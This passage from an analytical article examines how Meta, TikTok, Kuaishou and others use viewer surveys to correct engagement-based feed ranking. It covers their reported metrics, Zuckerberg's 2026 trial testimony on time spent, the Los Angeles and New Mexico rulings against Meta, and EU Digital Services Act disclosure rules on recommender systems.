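Here yᵢ is 1 if person i said yes and 0 if not, and aᵢ is the estimated probability that this person answers. Each enthusiast's answer now counts as 10 and each casual viewer's as 50, so the share is (400 + 150)/1,000, or 55%.

Google researchers worked on this problem in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Traverse, Potter and colleagues, 2020). At TikTok, Yu, Wen and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate aᵢ from facts such as how many surveys the person had submitted before (*USM*, 2024). They judged the correction by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For TikTok's satisfaction survey, AUC rose from 0.742 to 0.766. In the quarter of cases where people were least likely to answer, it rose from 0.71 to 0.855, although the researchers could check this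 only against the people in that quarter who did answer.

The correction fails if whether people answer depends on their opinion of the video. Someone who dislikes a video may swipe past it without answering the question, and a weight based on that person's age and history won't make up for the missing "no". Yu and colleagues add that some people may answer at random. Kuaishou also asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half the video, so it collects no answers about videos people reject immediately.

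TikTok adds its survey predictions to the final ranking score, each with its own weight. The simplified equation from 2021 did not include these predictions, so either TikTok added them later or the engineers left them out.

### What Meta's figures measure

Meta compared UTIS with the heuristics it had previously used to infer people's interests, and reports three measures of how well each method identified the videos that viewers said matched their interests. Accuracy is the share of all videos that the method classified correctly. Precision is the share of the videos it classified as matches that viewers also said were matches. Recall is the share of the videos viewers said were matches that the method also classified as matches.

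| | Earlier heuristics | UTIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Together, these percentages imply how many answers counted as yes. In both columns it works out at about 39%, which suggests that Meta used the same or similar test data. For 1,000 answers, the approximate counts are:

| | Earlier heuristics | UTIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
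| Matches picked out | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Non-matches wrongly picked out | 191 | 151 |
| Non-matches correctly left out | 416 | 456 |

The heuristics were a weak baseline. A method that called every video a non-match would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the heuristics were. UTIS is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it picks out still don't match the viewer's interests. Calculated from the counts, the correlation with the real answers is about 0.14 for the heuristics and 0.41 for UTIS. In the 2024 review of non-engagement signals by Cunningham and colleagues, one platform reported that its models of survey answers typically reached a correlation of about 0.2, though it may have used different questions and full rating scales.

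Social Media Today combined two different measures when it wrote that Meta's systems had achieved "48.3% alignment with true user interests" and that this had risen to more than 70%. Precision rose from 48.3% with the heuristics to 63.2% with UTIS, while accuracy rose from 59.5% to more than 70%. The 48.3% describes a method of labelling videos rather than the whole feed, so it doesn't mean that fewer than half of the Reels people saw matched their interests.

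Meta then ran A/B tests with over 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. If these are relative changes and 39 in 100 ratings were high before, about 41 would be high afterwards. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta doesn't say which actions count towards total engagement, how long the tests ran or how uncertain the results are.

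The ratings are good evidence that UTIS works as designed, because they come from real answers rather than the model's predictions. But they are responses to the same question that Meta trained the model on, so they can't show that people got more out of Reels in any other sense. Meta also doesn't compare UTIS with a method that uses the same engagement predictions but no survey answers, so the results don't show how much the answers contributed.

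### How much the survey changed

The survey lets Meta also train on whether people say a video matches their interests. If people often finish videos of car crashes and then answer "not at all", UTIS can learn that a long predicted viewing time doesn't always mean a video matches someone's interests.

If UTIS used only the engagement predictions as inputs, it would give the same q to any two videos with the same predicted likes, shares and viewing time, even if the viewer would rate them very differently. The survey answers would then mainly be used to set the weights on those predictions, which engineers would otherwise choose. This would still be better than guessing, because the weights would depend on what people say. The added features let UTIS distinguish between such videos, but Meta doesn't report how much they improve the model's predictions.

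Retention still mattered when Meta decided whether to use the model. Meta reports that every use of UTIS it tested improved its "tier 0 user retention metric", presumably one of its most important measures. It doesn't say whether it would have kept a version that raised interest ratings but made people come back less often.

Kuaishou gives the survey a more direct influence on its main ranking model. If engineers simply mixed the answers into the ordinary training data, the far more plentiful records of behaviour would drown them out. Li and colleagues therefore gave the answers a separate branch of the network with its own parameters. For each pair of videos in which the viewer preferred x⁺ to x⁻ in the questionnaire, they added this term to the main model's loss:

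L = −log σ( β [ log(π(x⁺)/r(x⁺)) − log(π(x⁻)/r(x⁻)) ] )

Here π is the main model's score, r is the survey branch's score, β is fixed at 0.1, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the main model raises the preferred video's score relative to the other video's. Kuaishou then ranks videos by the main model's output alone.

In seven-day tests in two parts of the service, the share of satisfied answers rose by 0.929% and 0.531%, and time in the app rose by 0.401% and 0.344%. Both measures also rose in YouTube's 2019 tests. Because they rose together, the results don't show which one Kuaishou would give up if the two conflicted.

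Li and colleagues argue that the questionnaire is valid because satisfied viewers also liked and watched more than they usually did. This agreement is reassuring, since a survey unrelated to anything people do would be suspect. But people are surveyed because their behaviour can mislead, and the survey would be unnecessary if its answers always matched their behaviour. The most important cases are therefore those where a person watches to the end and answers "dissatisfied".

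### "Matches my interests" and "was good for me"

A video can match someone's interests without doing them any good. A person trying to give up gambling may truthfully say that a video of betting tips matches their interests "a great deal". Conversely, a warning about a new bank fraud could save money for someone with no interest in banking or crime.

Meta's question is therefore good at catching cases where engagement signals mislead because people watch things they don't care about. It is much less useful when people care about a subject but wish they spent less time on it. In the two-selves model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user's reflective self could agree that the football clips match its interests and still prefer to be sleeping instead of watching them.

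A question about a single video also can't measure the overall effect of watching many. A viewer could rightly give each of 100 clips a 5 and still regret watching more than the first 20. The worth-your-time surveys come closer to measuring benefit, because respondents weigh a post against the time it took, but each question still covers only one post.

### Asking people whether they will come back

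In *Retentive Relevance*, a Meta paper at the ICWSM 2026 conference, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people how likely they were "to return to [platform] to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries on a large, unnamed platform between December 2024 and January 2025. In separate surveys, they asked whether a video matched people's interests (58,872 answers) and whether it was worth their time (76,263). The question about returning could appear after any recommended video, including one the person had skipped.

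The researchers first interviewed eight Americans, who thought aloud while answering, to check that people understood the question. When they then compared the surveys, answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with worth-your-time answers and 0.58 with interest answers, so the questions overlap but aren't interchangeable. For practical topics such as learning and DIY, answers about returning correlated more strongly with worth-your-time answers (0.69) than with interest answers (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, the correlation was stronger with interest answers (0.65) than with worth-your-time answers (0.51).

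Next, the researchers trained a model to predict whether each person would return the following day. The model used 28 days of past activity, activity on the survey day, what the person did with the video, and demographics. They then added the survey answer and checked whether this improved the predictions. They also tested "low-signal" users, people with little recorded activity.

| Information available | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | AUC, low-signal users |
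| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activity and background only | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Plus intention to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Plus worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Plus interest match | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning significantly improved the predictions. The interest question, on which UTIS is based, added little to what the model could already predict about the next day from behaviour. This doesn't make it a worse measure of value, since it may capture something that has little to do with whether a person opens the app the next day.

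The five-point gain in accuracy is large for one answer about one video, but part of it may have little to do with the video. Someone who opens the app every morning on the bus will probably say they are likely to return, regardless of what they just watched. The model accounts for past activity, but that wouldn't reflect a new job with a longer bus ride. To rank videos, a platform needs to know which of two videos would make the same person more likely to return, but this test compares different people.

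The gain also came from real answers, while the ranking system has to use predicted ones. To predict the answers, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on predicted actions, engagement rates, facts about the content and signs of negative feedback. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as yes, counted "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as no, and dropped the neutral answers. A real answer can contain information that the platform's records of behaviour lack. A prediction calculated from much the same records can combine them better, but it can't supply the missing information.

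The predicted probability, p, changes a video's score only if it is high or low:

- if p is above 0.76, add α
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p)
- otherwise, leave the score unchanged

Suppose α is 0.02 and β is 0.1. (The paper doesn't give the real values.) Three videos have these scores before the adjustment:

| Video | Original score | p | Adjustment | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
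| A | 0.23 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.80 | +0.02 | 0.23 |

The survey reverses the order here because the original scores were close. With these settings, the largest boost is 0.02 and the largest demotion is 0.038, so a video that led by more than 0.058 would stay ahead however people were likely to answer the survey.

The researchers set the upper threshold so that people would intend to return for 80% of the boosted videos. For demotions, they aimed to be right 60% of the time, which would mean that viewers would have come back for about 40% of the demoted videos with a clear answer.

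A 14-day A/B test compared this system with the existing ranking. The number of sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026), or about three extra visits for every 10,000. The like rate rose by 0.169 percentage points, and people skipped slightly fewer videos. The clearest changes were in complaints, with reported content down by 1.36 points and "Not interested" feedback down by 2.6. The model's inputs included signs of negative feedback, so some of this improvement might have been possible without a survey.

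### When surveys and quality ratings pay off

The review by Cunningham and colleagues dates from February 2024, before most of these results. It came out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven platforms, three universities and one institute. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual posts. Several reported that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but that others didn't, depending on the wording of the question and how they defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on whether such surveys helped retention.

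Companies have since published some:

| Source | Signal | Reported effect on retention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yu and colleagues | Improved model of TikTok's survey answers | +0.01% in a long-term test |
| Li and colleagues | Satisfaction with a Kuaishou video | +0.042% and +0.043% in LT7 over seven days |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | Intention to return | +0.030% in sessions over 14 days |
| Meta | Interest match on Reels | An increase, with no figure |

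*OneModel* labelled LT7 "long-term user value", while Li and colleagues list it as a retention metric. All of the effects are positive, and those with published numbers are tiny, though very small effects can still matter commercially on a service with a billion users. The companies measured the effects on their own services and had little reason to publish failures, so the table can't show how often surveys help.

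Quality ratings are another signal besides engagement that ranking can use. They score a post the same way for every viewer, for example as spam or clickbait. Many workshop participants had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, especially posts about politics or health and those with long chains of reshares. Giving quality more weight therefore usually reduces engagement at first, but it can be beneficial later, as it was when Facebook demoted clickbait and YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. Three weeks into YouTube's change, watch time was still down by 0.5%.

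Platforms sometimes accept a lasting loss because they have reasons besides retention to care about quality. Cunningham and colleagues list several, including advertisers, regulators and ethics. The benefit may also appear in a different measure. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to the worth-your-time survey cut views of misinformation by 12%. In 2022, Facebook found that predicting dislikes from simple negative feedback, such as closing a post, raised worth-your-time ratings by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. Platforms can therefore get some of the benefits of a new survey by making better use of existing buttons.

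Workshop participants thought that actions requiring effort or intent, such as writing a long comment, bookmarking a post or following an account, were better signs of future retention than quick actions. A platform can therefore improve retention by choosing better engagement signals, without surveying users.

### Does a question that predicts return measure value?

The best argument for the return question is that it makes people think before they answer. Someone who watched a stupid clip to the end can still say they wouldn't come back for more, which a formula based on watch time would miss. People also tend to return to things they value. The drop in complaints suggests the changed feed was less annoying.

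But people also return out of habit, and sometimes out of compulsion or a lack of alternatives, according to research cited in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024). Someone who feels unable to stop watching can honestly answer "very likely", even if they dislike the prospect, because the question is about what they expect to do.

Choosing questions by how well they predict retention makes this worse, because a survey is a useful check on retention only if the two can give different results. Suppose a company tests "Will you come back for more of this?" and "Are you glad you watched this?" For most videos, people give the same answer to both. For videos they watch compulsively, they answer yes to the first and no to the second, and then they come back. The first question predicts retention better, so the company keeps it and discards the second, which would have shown that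 people were returning to videos they weren't glad they watched.

Bakhshi and colleagues say openly that they designed their question to capture the intention to return, and it does. The claim in their subtitle to capture "long-term user value" is doubtful. They acknowledge in the limitations section that next-day predictions and a 14-day test don't establish effects on longer-run user value. They also name "optimizing for retention at the expense of well-being" as a risk in the ethics checklist and refer readers to the discussion section, which doesn't mention well-being.

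Platforms also choose questions for purposes other than retention. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former employees say Facebook chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Participants got different results depending on whether they asked if a post made someone angry or if it would make people angry. They also found that most people choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so a question with a low bar, such as whether a post was worth their time, can't separate good posts from excellent ones.

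Questions about someone's life or their experience of the whole service would come closer to "good for me", but ranking changes rarely change the answers measurably. Effects on well-being and other broad outcomes are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its meaningful-social-interaction ranking and found no difference in general well-being between them and a group that had gone without the change for six months. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding from such results that platforms have no effect on well-being, partly because experiments on individuals can miss wider effects.

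One platform at the workshop suggested asking people about a whole session as a compromise. Some companies already do this at the start of the next visit. Someone who gave every video a 5 the night before could then say they wished they had stopped an hour earlier.

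## Meta's stated purpose in court, and laws on disclosing what feeds optimise

Meta surveys Reels viewers because what people watch doesn't always match what interests them. In February 2026, Mark Zuckerberg told a Los Angeles jury, more simply, that people use a service more because it is valuable to them. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her depression. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, but TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Hers was the first of three bellwether trials, test cases that help the parties in thousands of similar suits predict how juries will respond.

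### Zuckerberg's testimony

Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, reminded Zuckerberg that he had told Congress he didn't give Instagram's staff goals to increase time spent on the app. Lanier showed the jury a 2015 email that included a goal of increasing time spent by 12%. The Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that he also showed later "milestones" that projected a rise in daily Instagram use from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026.

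Zuckerberg replied that Meta used to have goals for time spent, but he had decided to drop them and "we focused on utility and value instead". He called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, because he assumes people will do something more if it is valuable. He considers this different from telling a team to make people spend a certain amount of time. Lanier asked whether people might also do something more because they are addicted to it. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg answered. He accepted that this can be true, but didn't think it applied in this case.

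In a deposition recorded in 2025 for a separate lawsuit by the state of New Mexico, he had agreed that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" and said that Meta had focused on other metrics since "sometime during 2017" (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*).

Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, didn't believe the testimony. He objected in Education Week's *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026) that executives had stopped Instagram from removing visible like counts and cosmetic-surgery filters. This shows that Meta kept features its critics consider addictive, but a company could do that without having a target for how long people spend on its app.

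### Goals, forecasts and deciding metrics

Lanier and Zuckerberg were arguing about numbers that a company can use in different ways. A goal is a result a team is supposed to bring about, while a forecast is only what the company expects to happen. A deciding metric is the number the company uses to decide whether to keep a change to the feed.

The 2015 email set a goal, but it predates the change Zuckerberg described, so it doesn't contradict what he told Congress about how he manages Instagram now. It is harder to tell whether the milestones were goals or forecasts. They imply growth of 15% over three years, or just under 5% a year, and a company might need such a figure only to plan its servers and advertising sales. If use reached only 43 minutes in 2026, the milestone was a forecast if managers simply revised it, but a goal if they asked the Instagram team for a plan to gain the missing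 three minutes. The published testimony doesn't show which Meta would have done.

There is independent evidence that time isn't Meta's only deciding metric, since Facebook and Instagram have both kept ranking changes that reduced time spent. But the measures that replaced time also count what people do, such as commenting on Facebook or opening Instagram more often. Suppose Instagram's engineers raise the weight on viewing time and sessions increase. They keep the change, and people probably spend longer in the app, even though the team had no goal for time.

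Dropping a team's time goal also does not change the training objective. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a public description of how Facebook orders its Video tab, lists the main predictions the system makes about each video, including how long the user will watch and whether they will watch for more than 30 seconds. Engineers have to train models on records of viewing time to make such predictions. Zuckerberg could therefore be right about his teams' goals while the models still learn from time spent and the feed still ranks by it.

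### Does more use mean more value?

Zuckerberg assumes that if something is valuable, people will use it more. Even this assumption has exceptions. Someone who finds a flat through a Facebook group stops looking, and a better feed might let people catch up with their friends in ten minutes instead of twenty. In 2018 Zuckerberg predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook and that the time would be more valuable. He could plausibly reply that, over the years, people stay longest with a service that doesn't waste their time, but the milestones measured minutes per day, not whether people came back.

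To use time spent as a proxy, Meta needs the reverse inference, from more use to more value. An invented example shows why this doesn't follow. Meta tests 100 changes to the feed, of which 40 make it more valuable, and 36 of those 40 also raise time spent. Zuckerberg's assumption holds for 90% of the valuable changes. What a rise in time spent indicates still depends on the other 60:

| Other changes that raise time spent | All changes that raise time spent | Share of these that add value |
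| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 of 60 | 42 | 86% |
| 24 of 60 | 60 | 60% |
| 54 of 60 | 90 | 40% |

In the last row, time spent carries no information about value, because 40% of all changes add value anyway. Lanier's question about addiction was about the first column, which shows how often something raises use without being worth more to the user. Zuckerberg in effect answered that this is rare on Instagram.

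Meta's own research on teenagers gives some reason to doubt that longer visits show value. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes an internal presentation from August 2022, which reported that 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram showed behaviours associated with problematic use over a week, and that 7.4% used the app late at night, when it was probably displacing sleep. Longer visits by these teenagers are weak evidence of value, though the figures can't be used in the table because they count people instead of feed changes.

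An average can hide these users. If one person in 100 stays an hour longer each day and nobody else changes, average use rises by 0.6 minutes, a tenth of the increase from 40 minutes to 46.

Zuckerberg also appealed to Meta's self-interest. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* reports that he asked why anyone would stay with a product that gave them a bad experience. A week earlier, Adam Mosseri, now the head of Instagram, had similarly said that decisions that earn money but harm people's well-being are bad for the company in the long run, according to Huamani and Ortutay (2026) in *Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online*.

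This argument is about retention, which is weaker evidence of value than Meta needs. In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, people keep coming back to a feed that has lost most of its value. Zuckerberg's argument also assumes that people can stop using a service that is bad for them, which a plaintiff who says she was addicted denies.

### What the two courts decided

In March 2026, the Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. In early June, the judge rejected the companies' requests to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said that YouTube would appeal too.

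Kaley's lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what users post. The jury could therefore find Meta negligent without deciding what its ranking models predict or whether time spent is a fair proxy for value, so the verdict doesn't settle either question.

New Mexico's case against Meta had two phases, the first of which was about what Meta told people. In March, the jury in that phase decided that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, $375 million in total. The judge had told the jurors to count the people under 18 who used the platforms because they didn't know the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known.

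The second phase dealt with ranking more directly. The state argued that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that usually covers things like pollution and blocked roads. Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard this claim without a jury and agreed with the state on August 6. He found that Meta optimises its recommendation algorithms "to maximize engagement and time spent". He relied mainly on expert testimony by Narayanan, who had earlier analysed Twitter's published code. He also cited a 2023 Meta presentation that described the ranking of teenagers' feeds as "especially driven by engagement terms".

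The First Judicial District Court didn't publish any ranking weights, so the public still can't tell how much viewing time counts compared with a comment. The finding doesn't contradict Zuckerberg's account of his teams' goals, since a formula can keep rewarding predicted engagement after managers stop setting targets for time spent. Biedscheid also accepted that the platforms provide "a valuable service" to many New Mexicans, but he didn't treat this as a defence. A service can be valuable overall even if its ranking of posts harms some users.

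Narayanan told the court that Meta could instead ask users more often what they truly value, rely less on implicit signals and measure value over the long run. He testified that very short experiments were the common practice at Meta.

Biedscheid ordered none of this. He called the state's requests about the algorithm "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and compared granting them to putting a polluting factory into receivership to clean up its smoke. He said they would probably also violate the First Amendment and Section 230, because they would change how Meta displays content. He was reluctant, too, to restrict features such as algorithmic recommendations at one company while its competitors kept using them.

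The judge therefore held Meta liable for a nuisance it had helped cause by optimising for engagement, but he left the optimisation in place. He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treatment, and to change features that affect the feed's content less directly. Meta must hide like counts from users under 18 by default and stop most notifications to them at night and during school hours. It must also limit them to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, an average of three hours a day, so the limit affects only heavy users.

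Hay, Knauth and Jones (2026) report in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* that Meta will appeal. The required changes last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. More than 40 states and 1,300 school districts have brought public nuisance suits against social media companies, so other judges may have to decide whether they can order changes to ranking.

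### What European law requires platforms to disclose

The New Mexico court learned about Meta's ranking from internal documents and expert witnesses, but the European Union requires platforms to disclose some of this information publicly. Under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, platforms must explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must make clear why the system suggests certain content to a user, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms must also describe any options users have for changing these parameters. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them in the part of the service where the ranking happens.

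Article 38 adds a duty for the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests.

Neither article requires platforms to disclose the training objective or the deciding metric. The phrase "relative importance" comes closest to covering the weights, but a platform could write that comments matter more than likes because they take more effort, without giving a number. Companies can publish the numbers, as X has done.

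Article 38 doesn't prevent a platform from ranking by engagement, either. A feed that shows everyone the videos with the longest average watch time ranks purely by engagement without needing a profile of the viewer.

Regulators can find out more than ordinary users, who have only the companies' own explanations. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can require the largest platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their recommender systems, and it obtained internal documents in its TikTok case.

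### Can a reader work out what Facebook Video optimises?

Meta's system cards contain much of the information Article 27 requires, and the one for Facebook Video, updated in March 2025, is typical. A light model first picks about 1,000 videos. The system then calculates a relevance score for the top 200 and orders them, which Meta writes that it does by predicting which videos the user is most likely to engage with. A few lines later, Meta writes that the videos at the top are the ones the system predicts "will provide more value for you". It doesn't explain how engagement relates to value, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the two words refer to the same score.

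The card lists ten predictions. Besides the two about viewing time, they cover likes, reactions, comments, two kinds of sharing, taps on "Show more" and "Show less", and hiding or reporting a video. None is a prediction of how a user would answer a survey, although Meta notes that the list includes only some of the significant predictions. For each prediction, Meta names some of the information the model uses, such as which videos the user watched for less than three seconds.

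From this list, a reader could make a good guess at the training objectives. A model that predicts likes must learn from past likes, and a model that predicts viewing time must learn from seconds watched. The scoring formula is much harder to recover. If it is a weighted sum of ten predictions, the order of the videos depends on nine ratios between the weights, and Meta gives none of them. Watching the feed closely wouldn't fill the gap. When video A appears above video B, and no later adjustment has moved either one, a reader can infer that:

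Σₖ wₖ [pₖ(A) − pₖ(B)] > 0

Such inequalities from enough pairs of videos would narrow down the weights, but only for someone who knew the predictions pₖ, which Meta doesn't show to users. Meta also doesn't explain in the card how it decides whether to keep a change, so readers can't work out the deciding metric at all.

Meta's page on posts from friends, Groups and Pages sorts predictions by how well they indicate value, which is closer to the relative importance that Article 27 is about. The Facebook Video card has no such ranking. But the card alone can't show whether Meta complies, because Article 27 applies to Meta's terms and conditions.

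For videos that aren't personalised, the card sends users to the search box in another tab. The results there depend on what users type, so this isn't a feed. Meta may offer Europeans a better option, since it says the options vary between users.

The New Mexico ruling could bring these pages more readers. Biedscheid found that the home page of Meta's website had no direct link to its Transparency Center, where the company publishes its system cards but not the weights. He ordered Meta to show people in the state a banner linking to the center, at least once a month for adults and once a week for those under 18.

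### Ranking for long-term user value

Disclosure alone doesn't change what a feed ranks by. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), a short companion to *Better Feeds*, proposes that platforms design their feeds around users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", which in the two-selves model belong to the reflective self. Each platform could choose how to do this.

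The institute considers users' choices in controls and settings the best evidence of such preferences. Few people use these, so a platform could also look at which accounts users follow, or survey some users and predict how the others would answer. It could also have a small group of users discuss at length what the feed should aim for, and apply their conclusions to everyone. The institute wants any prediction of long-term value to rest on wishes that users, or a representative sample of them, have expressed, and not on engagement alone.

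By this standard, Zuckerberg's assumption that people use valuable things more doesn't count as evidence. YouTube's predicted star ratings and Meta's predicted survey answers come closer to meeting it, since both extrapolate from what people said. But a question about whether a video matches someone's interests isn't about their long-term aspirations.

The institute suggests that outsiders survey a platform's users to check whether it is succeeding. If "meaningful numbers" of them regret their experience or report losing self-control, the design is failing them. This would catch late-night scrolling that counts as a success when platforms are judged by time spent. But a regret rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose 30% of people with a ranked feed regret their time on the app. If 28% of a randomly chosen group with a chronological feed say the same, the ranking accounts for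 only two percentage points. Usually only the platform can assign people to feeds at random, so outside surveyors would depend on the company they are examining.

The preferred evidence can also mislead, because people who change their settings may differ from those who don't, and the accounts people follow partly reflect what the feed has already shown them. A feed could also satisfy its users' considered wishes while harming others. In the 2023 audit of Twitter, ranking by stated preference removed tweets by people's political opponents, and YouTube holds back some conspiracy videos that their viewers would rate highly. The institute's definition covers value to the user, so a platform would need another standard for these cases.

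Letting each platform choose its own measure also makes the proposal hard to enforce. A company can choose a survey question that people answer favourably, or one that mostly predicts whether they come back. A court enforcing "long-term value" would face the problem Biedscheid saw in the state's requests. A law could specify the survey question, the comparison group and the difference that counts as a failure. Lawmakers would then have to decide which question captures value, and companies would have a strong reason to improve the answers to that question alone.

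Biedscheid wrote that legislators or the executive should set limits on features used across the industry. He cited a 2026 advisory by the US Surgeon General, which has no legal force but recommends that companies design for well-being and remove recommendation algorithms meant to maximise screen time. In KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), Attorney General Raúl Torrez said that his office would present a bill to the state legislature within weeks. He described it as a way to use new technology to protect children online, but didn't mention ranking by long-term value in his published remarks.
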